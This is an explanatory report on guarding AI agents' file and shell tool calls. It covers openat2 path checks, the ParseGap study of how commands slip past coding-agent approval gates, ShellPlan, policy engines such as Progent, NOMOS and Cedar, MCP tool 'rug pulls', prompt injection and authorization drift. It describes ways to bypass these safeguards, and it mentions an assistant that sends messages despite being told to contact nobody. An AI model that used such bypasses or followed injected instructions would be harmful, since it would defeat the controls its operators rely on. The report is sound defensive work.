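The first fix is to resolve the path, then compare the result with the permitted folder component by component. The harness should resolve the path from the same current directory and root directory that the tool will use. This handles neighbouring folders, `..` and symbolic links, provided nothing changes afterwards.

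The harness can avoid this problem by opening the file once and using that open file for every later step. When a program opens a file, Linux returns a number called a file descriptor, which refers to the file itself. If somebody then renames the PDF or puts a different file under its old name, the descriptor still refers to the original. For the invoice, the harness would open the PDF, look up which file it had opened, check the result, and pass the contents to the mail tool instead of the path. It should open and check the file before it shows the clerk an approval prompt, so that the clerk approves the file that the tool will send.

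A program can still change what the harness will read through a descriptor by writing into the existing PDF. If the exact contents matter, the harness must copy them before asking for approval. A descriptor also doesn't help with an address that the agent read from an email two steps earlier. In that case, either the agent has to read the source again just before acting, or the receiving service has to reject a request based on an outdated version.

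On Linux, programmers can avoid a separate check by using the `openat2` system call, which can have the kernel enforce the boundary while it resolves the path. According to its manual, as reproduced by CS50, the call's restrictions are mainly for trusted programs that must handle untrusted paths. A harness that receives a path from a model is such a program.

The harness opens `/srv/accounts/clients` at startup and keeps the descriptor. For each call, it gives the kernel that descriptor, the relative path `northwind/2026-03-invoice.pdf`, and one or more flags. Android's copy of the kernel's header file summarises the flags. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel refuses the request if a `..`, a symbolic link or an absolute path would lead out of the folder. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` makes the kernel treat the folder as the root directory, so a link to `/etc` leads to a folder named `etc` inside `clients`,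 if there is one. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` blocks all symbolic links, and `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` stops the path from crossing into another mounted file system.

Because the kernel applies these limits at each step of the same walk that opens the file, an attacker can't swap in a link between the check and the opening. The methods compare as follows:

| Problem | Comparing components of the text | Resolving, then comparing | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` |
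|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring folder with a similar name | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| `..` that leads outside | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Symbolic link that leads outside | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Link swapped in after the check | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
| Other file system mounted inside the folder | Misses it | Misses it | Needs `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` as well |
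| Hard link to a file that also has a name elsewhere | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Another client's invoice in the permitted folder | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The stricter flags can block legitimate work. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` will do so if the company keeps some client folders on a network drive, and `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` will do so wherever staff use links for convenience. The call is also less convenient to program with. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, has no dedicated function for it, so programmers have to invoke it through a general-purpose one.

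The last row of the table matters most for the accounts agent. All of these methods keep the agent inside a folder, but its most likely mistake is to pick the wrong file within that folder. A narrower boundary helps. For the clerk's request, the harness could open `clients/northwind` and resolve everything beneath it, but something must first determine that the request concerns Northwind.

`openat2` protects only the programs that use it. When the agent runs a shell command, the shell may expand the text into other names, and the programs it starts may open files without `openat2`. To cover these cases, the operating system has to restrict the whole process, for example with Landlock or a separate mount namespace.

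### When the right path has two readers

A file path cannot express a rule that lets one program read a file but forbids another. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a research group that uses Claude Code to work on a fluid flow simulator. Some of the simulator's source files contain unpublished models, or licensed models that the group may not share. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. Yet the agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account.

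Roy considered fifteen ways in which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent, and asked which of them the group's defences would refuse. The container refused none, since the protected files had to be inside it for the build to work. The other two layers divided the cases like this:

| Layer that refuses the access | Kinds of access |
|---|---|
| Both the permission rules and the sandbox | 2 |
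| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

Only the permission rules cover the harness's built-in file tools, and the sandbox doesn't apply to them. For shell commands, the rules miss any command that reaches the file without matching a listed pattern, but the sandbox still applies. In the five cases that neither layer covers, the agent reads the file through a program that the rules already permit. Correct path resolution wouldn't help in those cases, because the program may open exactly the file it names.

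The counts come from one author's analysis of one installation. Roy saw the defences refuse two of the fifteen kinds of access, and worked out the rest from the configuration, the vendor's documentation and the behaviour of the shell. The table shows that a refusal by one layer is poor evidence that a file is inaccessible, but it can't show how often a leak would occur, because each kind of access stands for a whole class.

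Text rules need a lot of upkeep. The group's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, although the group was protecting only two paths throughout. The last revision added 30 rules for commands already on the list, after Roy found that fifteen of them were blocked for the protected folder but not for the protected file. The group now generates the rules for both paths from one inventory so that the same commands are blocked for each.

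The rules also stopped harmless work. In seven weeks of use, the harness blocked 64 commands, 54 of which were chains of commands in which only one part matched a rule. Roy attributed just four of the blocks to the protected files, though the sorting method may have undercounted them.

To enforce the group's rule properly, a check would have to run when a file is opened and identify which program will use the contents. It would also have to prevent the agent from gaining the compiler's permission by starting the compiler, and Roy found no existing system that does this. It would also have to limit the compiler's output, because error messages include the faulty line and the finished program contains the models' numerical constants.

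The closest workable arrangement is a broker, a separate program that runs under a second user account, the only one that can read the protected files. The agent asks the broker to build a given version of the code, using build instructions that the agent can't edit, and receives a filtered reply. Error messages in the reply reveal some protected text, but if the broker reports only whether the build succeeded, the agent loses information it needs to correct its work. Roy's group accepts that leak and still lets the agent read the compiler's messages.

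## Can a checker know what a shell command will do?

Neither `openat2` nor a rule on `read_file` applies when the accounts agent uses `run_shell`. Many harnesses check the command's text before running it. Predicting what the command will do from its text is hard because a shell command is a small program, and the text often doesn't name the files it will use.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether Northwind's invoices are small enough to email. It writes:

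`wc -c /srv/accounts/clients/northwind/*.pdf`

The command `wc -c *.pdf` counts the bytes in each PDF in the current folder. The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any run of characters. According to *3.5.8 Filename Expansion* in GNU's manual for the Bash shell, Bash replaces such a pattern with a sorted list of the files that match it. If the folder holds three PDF invoices, `wc` receives three paths, none of which is in the command. If a colleague saves a fourth PDF just before the command runs, `wc` receives four. If there are no PDFs, Bash normally leaves the pattern as it is, so `wc` looks for a file literally named `*.pdf`.

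### How the shell fills in a command

The Open Group (2024), which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, defines the shell as an interpreter for a language. The shell splits a command line into words and operators and groups them into commands. It then expands the words by inserting the values of variables, running any commands whose output belongs in the line, splitting the results into separate words, and replacing wildcards with file names. Finally, it connects input and output to any files the line mentions and starts the program.

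| Construct | Harmless example | What settles which files `wc` or the script will use |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard | `wc -c northwind/*.pdf` | The contents of the folder at that moment |
| Variable | `wc -c "$INVOICE"` | The variable's value when the command runs |
| Command substitution | `wc -c $(cat to_send.txt)` | The output of `cat` |
| Pipe | `cat to_send.txt \| xargs wc -c` | The text that `cat` passes to `xargs`, which turns it into arguments |
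| Script | `sh month_end.sh` | The script's contents when the shell reads it |

Command substitution is particularly awkward because a checker can't determine what `wc` will receive without running `cat` or doing the same work itself. Expansion can even supply the program's name, since the shell expands the first word of a command before it looks for a program to start. In a script, the shell runs each complete command before it parses the next, so one line can change which files the next line touches by changing a variable or moving to another folder.

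Shells also differ in how they expand text. GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions* lists brace expansion as Bash's first step. This step turns `{march,april}.pdf` into `march.pdf` and `april.pdf`, but a checker that applies only the basic POSIX steps would treat the original text as one name.

Researchers have described these rules exactly. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) models word expansion as a seven-state machine that ends with a list of strings or an error. But even an exact model needs the current variables and folder contents to produce that list. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) mentions ABash, a static analyser that checks scripts without running them. ABash found bugs in scripts from several open-source projects, but it may miss bugs or report false ones because the shell language is so dynamic.

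After processing a command, the shell passes a program such as `wc` a plain list of strings. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in this list marks which strings are file names, numbers or options. Each program interprets the strings in its own way, and programs have no standard way to report invalid arguments. For example, one flag determines whether the deletion program `rm` deletes a folder and everything in it or refuses. A checker therefore has to know the rules of each program it allows.

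Some developers write lists of forbidden commands instead. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which researchers evaded between 69.0% and 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass.

### Two readings of one command

In many coding agents, an approval gate parses each shell command and checks the result against its rules to decide whether to allow the command, ask the user or refuse. If the gate allows the command, it passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested how far the two parses differ in eight products: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

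ParseGap is a differential test, which gives the same input to two systems and compares the results. It first runs the vendor's unmodified checker on a command and records the verdict. Separately, it runs the command through Bash in a container with no network connection and records which programs start and which files change. Before every run, it resets the workspace, the folder where the agent is supposed to work.

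The definition of a violation combines the verdict with the effects. Let s be the text of the command, and σ the state in which it runs, meaning the workspace, the files outside it and the environment variables. Let Eff(s, σ) be the effects that Bash produces, Π the policy, and δ(s) the gate's decision. Then:

The gate commits a violation on s if δ(s) = allow and Eff(s, σ) contains at least one effect that Π prohibits.

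A command that looks dangerous but does nothing therefore doesn't count against a gate. The main policy was read-only. It allowed 18 inspection programs, such as `ls`, `cat` and `wc`, plus a few restricted uses of others, and prohibited every lasting change to a file and every program not on the list. Reading a file is not an effect under this definition, so ParseGap would record no violation if the accounts agent printed another client's invoice with `cat`.

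Li distinguishes three kinds of divergence between what a gate approves and what happens:

| Divergence | What goes wrong | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The gate and Bash disagree about where a command ends or which words it contains | A defect in a shared parser hid a second command from Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI |
| Utility arguments | They agree about the command, but its arguments, settings or redirected output make an approved program write a file or start another program | Every gate allowed some of the 55 test cases, from 9 in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code |
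| Confinement | The gate's approval also weakens the sandbox | In Codex CLI, a matching allow rule switched off a read-only sandbox that would have stopped the change |

A better parser would not fix the argument cases, because the parsers had already parsed those commands correctly. Blocking known dangerous arguments one by one is not enough either. Mistral Vibe has 15 handwritten guards for individual programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 cases.

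Li counted 17 root causes after merging variants of the same fault. Seven were parsing faults, and five involved arguments, environment settings or redirected output. One came from the order in which permission rules override each other, and two came from the sandbox or a classifier that labels commands as dangerous. The other two were default settings that let commands run without approval when no user is present.

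Li found 171 public security advisories about bypasses of shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 58 were spread over ten mainstream coding agents and 113 were in a single open-source agent, OpenClaw. These counts don't show which products are safer, because they also depend on how many people were looking for flaws in each one.

To see whether a model would trigger the flaws, Li ran all eight products with two current models. Each of the 16 combinations produced at least one prohibited effect, though Continue's default settings had allowed the commands anyway in its two combinations. Li explicitly asked the models to run the test commands, so the trials show that models can trigger the flaws but not how often they would in ordinary work. One model caused the intended effect in 45 of 46 trials and the other in 34. In nine of the second model's 12 misses, it made no shell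 call, so the gate did not cause those misses.

*ParseGap* is a preprint by a single author, Li, and no other group has repeated the work yet. Li reported the new flaws privately on 22 November 2026, gave the vendors 90 days to fix them, and withheld the exact inputs that trigger the unpatched ones. Until Li releases those inputs, outsiders can check the argument but can't rerun those tests. The maintainers of Roo Code and Continue had already archived their projects, so users of those two may never get a fix.

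### Running only what the gate has read

The harness must execute exactly what it has checked. ShellPlan, the fix Li proposes in the same paper, reads the command text once, turns it into a plan, checks the plan, and carries it out itself without a shell. This is similar to checking and using a file through the same open file descriptor.

ShellPlan first compiles the command, which means translating it into a structure in which every part has a definite role. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash. The name of each program must be written out in full, though arguments may still contain variables, wildcards and command substitutions. For the invoice command, the plan would contain:

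- the program `wc`
- the option `-c`
- one argument, made of a fixed folder path, a wildcard and the ending `.pdf`
- no redirected input or output

If the command uses a feature outside the subset, ShellPlan refers it to the user and runs none of it. Otherwise it checks the plan against the policy and against a specification for each program. Each specification lists the options and the number of file names that ShellPlan accepts, and anything not listed goes to the user. For example, one text utility writes its output to the second file name it receives, so its specification accepts only one file name. These specifications cover 20 utilities.

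ShellPlan has not yet determined which invoices the wildcard will match. It expands the wildcard just before running `wc`, then checks the full argument list again. It also verifies that the program file is outside the workspace, where an attacker might have planted a false `wc`. Finally, it calls `execve`, the system call that starts a program with a given list of arguments. `wc` receives the three paths that ShellPlan just checked, and no shell can reinterpret them.

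The specifications matter as much as the single reading. An earlier prototype without them still allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases. Some programs need checks beyond their arguments. For instance, `git` can start other programs named in a project's configuration, so ShellPlan checks that configuration against a list of permitted settings before each use. If a command sends its output to a file, ShellPlan opens the path folder by folder without following symbolic links, and rejects an existing file that has more than one hard link. ShellPlan never changes the sandbox settings, which rules out the confinement fault found in Codex CLI.

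ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. The cases are less varied than you might expect from the total, because 2,685 came from automatic mutation and 968 from templates, and Li didn't remove duplicates between the six collections. In a separate test of whether ShellPlan simply refuses everything, it referred 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands to the user and allowed none of 316 commands that were not read-only. Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI each allowed two of the 316 and referred 28 and 37 of the harmless ones, respectively. The gates that referred the fewest harmless commands allowed at least 12 of the 316.

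Li then gave ten models the same 19 tasks under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Attack runs that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 of 90 | 84 of 100 | 2.11 ms |
| A second language model as judge | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.28 ms |

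Zero successful attacks in 90 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. The checking time is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to write its next step. The main drawback is that the models failed to complete 19 harmless tasks with ShellPlan that they had completed without protection.

### Who bears the cost

ShellPlan reduced the number of harmless tasks completed mostly among the smaller models. Of the ten models tested, the six frontier models completed all 60 of their harmless tasks unguarded and 56 under ShellPlan, while the four smaller ones fell from 33 of 40 to 18. ShellPlan therefore mainly hinders people who run small models, perhaps to save money or to keep confidential files on their own machines.

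The results also depended on the kind of task. Four of the ten harmless tasks specified shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, to test whether a model could recover from a refusal. ShellPlan refused the first attempt in all 40 of these runs, but the models still finished 25 by rewriting the command or using another tool. On ordinary development tasks, the frontier models finished as many with ShellPlan as without it, while the smaller models finished 13 of 24 with it and 17 without it.

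No one was available to approve anything in this benchmark, so every referral amounted to a refusal. In the accounts office, the clerk could approve the command, so more tasks would succeed, but the clerk would have to interpret a line of shell that the software had referred without interpreting.

How often a checker refuses read-only commands also depends on how a harness usually writes them. Li replayed the steps that only read files from recorded sessions of software-engineering agents. ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 such steps in the SWE-bench Verified collection, but none of 108 from agents that used the OpenHands harness. Every OpenHands command began with `cd`, which changes the current folder and which ShellPlan doesn't support. Missing support for `cd` and the line-numbering program `nl` caused 198 of the 221 refusals across both groups. Both look possible to add, although `cd` would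 require ShellPlan to track the current folder from one command to the next.

One risk of replacing the shell is that the replacement may produce different output. ShellPlan's output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons from the SWE-bench sessions. Before the test, Li had registered a prediction of no mismatches, but a second collection of commands disproved it. In one pipeline, ShellPlan gave a nested command no input and printed an empty value where Bash printed the text. This caused no forbidden effect, but an agent could act on the wrong output.

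### What the proofs assume

Li's first theorem, single interpretation, covers ShellPlan's own behaviour. If ShellPlan rejects a command at the authorisation stage, it starts only a fixed set of harmless probes. If it approves the command, every program it starts directly is either one of those probes or a part of the plan that passed every check, and none of the original text reaches a shell. The proof is by induction on the plan's depth. ShellPlan starts a plan's programs at only one place in its code, after the checks, and a nested command substitution is always a smaller plan than the one around it.

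The second theorem limits which programs an approved plan may run and which files it may change. It requires two assumptions and applies only when every program in the plan has a specification.

The first assumption is that everything outside the workspace is trustworthy, including installed programs, the user's configuration and the environment variables ShellPlan inherits. Under this assumption, an attacker can control only the text the agent reads and the files inside the workspace. A malicious build script like the one Zhong and colleagues describe, which alters the user's configuration, would break this assumption for later commands.

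The second assumption is that each utility behaves as its specification describes. It must interpret its options as ShellPlan does, write no unexpected files and start no unexpected programs. Li tested this on the versions installed in the container. The final version of ShellPlan matched the utilities across 1,213 options on whether an option takes the next word as its value, after an earlier round had found nine mismatches. In 765 monitored runs with the permitted `git` settings, no outside program started. An update to a utility could make its specification wrong, so a company would have to repeat these tests after each upgrade.

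The second theorem doesn't cover programs that run a project's own code. When Li allowed the test program `pytest`, 44 of 398 approved steps had prohibited effects, all from `pytest`. Developers frequently run tests, so a coding agent will often need programs whose effects ShellPlan can't bound, and a sandbox has to contain them.

The guarantees are also limited to commands that pass through the gate. Li found that Codex CLI ran a `git` command at startup, and that an untrusted project's settings could make this command start a program outside the sandbox before the model had written anything. The theorems do not cover confidentiality, which Li excludes from the threat model. In the accounts office, ShellPlan would approve `wc` or `cat` on any client's folder, because both programs would do what their specifications describe.

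The preprint contains only sketches of the proofs. Li plans to release the full proofs and the code after the disclosure period, so nobody else can yet check that the program matches the theorems. Such a check would be worthwhile because line-by-line review and fuzzing found 14 security flaws in two earlier versions of ShellPlan, and the final version still has one known gap in its protection of `git` files when a policy allows writing.

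### More specifications, or less shell

Twenty utilities is a small number, and writing specifications by hand is slow. Lamprou and colleagues built Caruca, a system that derives them automatically. Caruca uses a language model to extract a program's options and arguments from its manual. It then runs the program with many combinations of these on many arrangements of files, and records the program's system calls and file changes. For `rm` alone, it generates more than 8.7 million combinations of arguments and files. Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands that already had handwritten ones.

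Lamprou and colleagues designed Caruca for tools that speed up scripts and find bugs in them, where an incomplete specification does less harm than in a security gate. By default, Caruca tries at most four options at a time, and it never varies the environment variables, which were one source of the violations Li found. ShellPlan could still use such specifications if it refused every untested combination and continued to restrict the variables. The evidence would still be a finite set of runs, and no attacker would have searched for exceptions.

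Another approach is to keep shell text out of the decision. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that receives the operation, the actual files it will affect and the program's identity. A separate component can extract these from a command, but it marks pipes and command substitutions as undecidable. The agent can also send a structured request with typed fields, which leaves no shell syntax to interpret. When a later step needs the gate's approval, the gate issues a single-use credential tied to the full arguments, the file's identity and a fingerprint of its contents. If somebody replaced the March PDF after the approval, the credential would no longer match.

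Jing tested the gate on 65 scripts. 25 had harmful effects without the gate and none did with it, while all eight harmless scripts still ran. Bash interpreted these scripts after the gate had read their text, so the test still involved two readings, which only the structured requests avoid. Jing also found and repaired a fault much like the one in the Filesystem MCP server's error handling. When the component failed to parse a command, it passed on an empty list of targets, and the gate allowed the command because the list contained nothing to refuse.

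For measuring the PDFs in the invoice job, the company could replace the shell with a tool such as `invoice_sizes(client)`, which lists the PDFs in one client's folder and returns their sizes. The harness would then only need to check the client's name, although it would still need a rule for which clients the agent may ask about.

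## Can rules written in advance govern arguments nobody has seen?

A policy engine is a program that intercepts each call an agent makes to its tools and applies rules to it. A rule might limit which clients `invoice_sizes` may cover. The engine looks for rules that match the tool's name and arguments, checks context such as the user and the task, and returns a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask a person.

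Microsoft offers an open-source engine for checking tool calls against a policy, the Agent Governance Toolkit, because MCP has no built-in step for doing so. In Microsoft's own trial of 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, an agent restrained only by written instructions broke the policy at a rate of 27%.

For the clerk's request about Northwind, the accounts office might use this policy:

- Allow `list_files` anywhere in `/srv/accounts/clients`, and `read_file` inside its `northwind` folder.
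- Allow `send_email` if the attachment matches `northwind/YYYY-MM-invoice.pdf` and the company's customer register lists the recipient under Northwind.
- Ask the clerk if the attachment matches but the recipient is some other address ending in `@northwind.example`.
- Deny every other call.

Suppose the register lists only `accounts@northwind.example`. The engine would treat three calls as follows:

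| Call | Why | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` on Northwind's March PDF | The file is in Northwind's folder | Allow |
| `send_email` with that PDF to `billing@northwind.example` | The domain is right, but the address is not in the register | Ask |
| `send_email` with that PDF to `billing@northwind-pay.example` | No rule covers this address | Deny |

The company wrote these rules before anyone knew which address the agent would find in the saved email, but the rules still produce sensible decisions. The engine also treats identical calls the same way, whatever the model has read. However, it would let the agent send February's invoice to the registered address, because that file also matches the pattern.

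### Describing values that don't exist yet

A denylist names forbidden calls and lets everything else through. An allowlist names permitted calls and blocks the rest. The author of an allowlist can describe the permitted values one by one, by a pattern, or by a type, which is a category that the harness can verify. These choices have different effects when April's invoice appears:

| Rule for the attachment | Example | April's invoice | Mistakes still possible |
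|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | Anything except files in `payroll` | Allowed | Any file that nobody thought to forbid |
| Allowlist of exact values | `northwind/2026-03-invoice.pdf` | Blocked until someone updates the list | Sending March's invoice twice |
| Allowlist by pattern | `northwind/YYYY-MM-invoice.pdf` | Allowed | Another month's invoice |
| Allowlist by type | Any invoice that the accounting system has issued | Allowed once issued | Another client's invoice |

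The type in the last row is more specific than most. Tool definitions usually use only broad types such as text or number, and a text type accepts any path.

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, argue that exact lists are impractical for many agents, since a travel assistant's policy would have to name every destination and landmark. Their system instead derives patterns from recordings of normal use during a trial period, and also records which tools may follow each other. The method relies on the trial period containing nothing misleading. Administrators can remove rare inputs before the system learns from them, but a rare input may be legitimate, such as an accounts office's invoice to a client it bills once a year.

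Exact lists work for values that change slowly. Staff already maintain a customer register, for example, so a rule that checks addresses against it can accept a new client's address without anyone editing the policy. A rule can also depend on where the agent got a value, if the harness tracks the source.

### Tool names are names too

A rule about `send_email` is useful only if that name refers to the program the rule was written for. The harness looks up the name in a table of tools called a registry. With MCP, the harness fills the registry at runtime from definitions that the servers supply, each with a name, description and list of parameters.

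Two servers can offer tools with the same name. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a test in which Cursor, a coding application, always ran whichever tool came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other one. Cursor put the server's name in front of each tool's name, a practice known as namespacing, but ignored the prefix when it ran the call. Namespacing therefore helps only if the harness uses the full name in the list it shows the model, in the policy check and in the final lookup.

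A server can also exploit the gap between check and use by changing a tool after the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull" and notes that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes. According to *ETDI* (2025), which proposes a more secure tool definition, clients often base that approval on the tool's name.

Pinning guards against changes to a tool's definition after the user has approved it. At approval, the harness stores a cryptographic hash of the whole definition. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the definition changes. Before each call, the harness compares the current definition with the stored hash, and if they don't match, it blocks the tool until someone approves the new version. Pinning doesn't detect new code behind an unchanged definition, which *MCP-38* also lists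 as a threat. To guard against that, the company has to run a fixed version of the server itself or get proof of what the remote server is running.

If a tool's definition was already malicious when it was pinned, pinning preserves it. Microsoft's toolkit therefore scans each definition before it reaches the model, checking for hidden instructions and names that imitate those of other tools. The scanner can miss malicious text it doesn't recognise, so a clean scan doesn't show that a definition is harmless as reliably as a matching hash shows that it hasn't changed.

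### Rules that people write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. If no rule applies, the agent goes ahead, so an AgentSpec policy works like a denylist, although a check can contain an allowlist. Somebody has to program each check, including the one that determines whether a recipient belongs to the family.

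The group tested handwritten rules on an agent that controls a robot. The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The group also gave a coding agent risky instructions. Of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, the rules flagged 333, and the researchers let 58 of those proceed after inspecting them and finding them harmless. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that the rule language can express known risks, but not how well it works on new ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a sample of cases, those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

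Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, March 2026) announced a service that applies Cedar policies to agents' tool calls. Customers can write rules in English, which the service converts to Cedar. All traffic between the agent and its remote tools passes through a gateway, which AWS says blocks everything by default once a customer attaches a policy. Because the gateway is separate from the agent's code, a security team can change the rules without modifying the agent.

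Cedar has stronger evidence behind its behavior than most policy languages do. According to *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), Cedar's developers verified what policies mean using a model in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proof covers only the model; they tested the working engine against it by giving both the same random inputs and comparing the results.

Software can also analyse an individual Cedar policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate an agent's instructions into Cedar. It builds a schema (a formal list of the tools and their arguments) from the MCP definitions and checks the generated policy against it. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that earlier systems of this kind test only for general faults, such as rules that are invalid, have no effect or conflict.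 A policy that lets the accounts agent send any invoice to any address has none of these faults. *AutoCedar* therefore tests each rule against a target that people have reviewed for that requirement.

### A new policy for each task

The Northwind policy fits only one request, and writing one by hand for every invoice would be impractical. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write each policy from the user's request and the list of tools. A rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet set conditions, such as equalling a value, belonging to a set or matching a pattern. The engine applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message explaining why, so it can try something else.

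The agent learns more as it works, so the model may propose a new policy after a tool returns a result. That result may contain an attacker's instructions. To limit the damage, Progent uses a constraint solver to compare the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ without asking only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval if the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval.

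A policy can meet this guarantee and still allow the wrong calls. The clerk's request names no address, so the first policy might allow `send_email` to anyone. After the agent reads the saved email, the model proposes restricting the recipient to `billing@northwind.example`, and the solver accepts this because it removes permissions. If an attacker had written the email, the solver would accept a restriction to the attacker's address for the same reason. A first policy without `send_email` would be safer, because the clerk would have to approve adding it and could check the address.

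Progent cut the share of successful prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. It accepted every policy expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates are evidence for the policies the model wrote, not for the approval step. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so reviews of them would be fairly rare.

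In *NOMOS*, a rival group (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reported weaker results from running Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, down from 46.5%. In all 16 successful attacks, the user's request had not named the account to be paid. One request only asked to pay a bill "like last month". The clerk's request doesn't name the account either.

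### Proving that a policy does what its conditions require

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further than comparing two policies. A language model turns a safety request into a Python function that decides whether an action may proceed. It also writes preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. The system tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program that tries to prove

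{preconditions} policy {postconditions}

If the preconditions hold at the start, the proof guarantees the postconditions at the end for every input, including addresses nobody has seen. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work.

For the accounts agent, the function might take a recipient and a list of approved addresses, and Nagini could prove the postcondition that it returns "allow" only if the recipient is on the list. But at runtime another call to a language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's data. If that model took the approved addresses from a malicious email, the function would allow the attacker's address and still satisfy its postcondition.

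The conditions may also be wrong. The system can ask the user about anything unclear in the request, but when no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself. The proofs in VeriGuard, Progent and Cedar concern the policy or the policy language, and do not show that the agent will do what the clerk wanted.

### Turning a written policy into a gate

Many organisations have written rules, such as that staff may pay only known suppliers. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a document of such rules into a gate. A language model reads each clause five times and proposes rules, and the compiler keeps those that win a majority. Each rule links certain tools to a condition from a fixed list, which people prepare in advance for each field of work. The gate runs without a language model and takes a few microseconds per decision.

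The gate uses only facts from fields in tool results and from the user's own messages. If an injected instruction makes the model claim that the clerk approved a payment, the claim has no effect. The tests did not include an attacker who alters the fields the rules use, such as the payment history.

Yu and colleagues found that rules extracted by a model are often unusable. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. The compiler catches this by checking whether a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it. It also checks whether each tool has the argument the rule reads, and whether the condition can ever be met. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. In a separate trial without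 checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

A working rule may still be wrong. A telecoms company's policy required a check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. The group found the error by replaying old sessions through the gate, which refused 47 of 49 payment requests in sessions that had gone well. The replay did not catch every such fault, and one airline rule went on to refuse cabin upgrades that the written policy permits.

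On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the gate reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. On the shop tasks, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The researchers counted violations with separate handwritten rules, which cover only 16 clauses of the airline policy and 11 of the shop policy. More than half of the remaining shop violations involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

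AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. They revised the banking policy after seeing it block harmless work, so their results may understate how much it interferes with such work. On the banking tasks, no attack reached its goal in 288 attempts, but in eight of them the agent responded to the injected instruction by paying somebody already in the user's payment history, which the policy allows.

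### When each call is allowed but the sequence isn't

Several permitted calls can together do something nobody authorised. Microsoft says its toolkit can't yet detect this. In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this authorization drift. In their example, a user asks an assistant to find free times in a calendar without contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches related emails, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. It has standing permission to use these tools, so checking each call separately would allow every step.

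Their checker starts from a grant, a formal statement of what the session may do, which another trusted system must supply. Each accepted call leaves a record of the remaining authority. The next call must build on an accepted call and stay within the authority that call left. It may use only files and accounts that the grant covers or that come from earlier outputs the checker has verified. For example, a mention of a sister company in Northwind's email doesn't entitle the agent to open that company's folder.

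Zhang and colleagues built 1,248 test workflows, of which 1,008 contained a step that the checker should block. The checker missed none of these, while the best simpler method missed 509. On a selected set of plans written by a language model, the checker caught 92.8% of the bad ones, compared with 68.8% for the best simpler method. They did not measure how often drift happens in real use, and the checker does not detect whether the grant was too broad to begin with.

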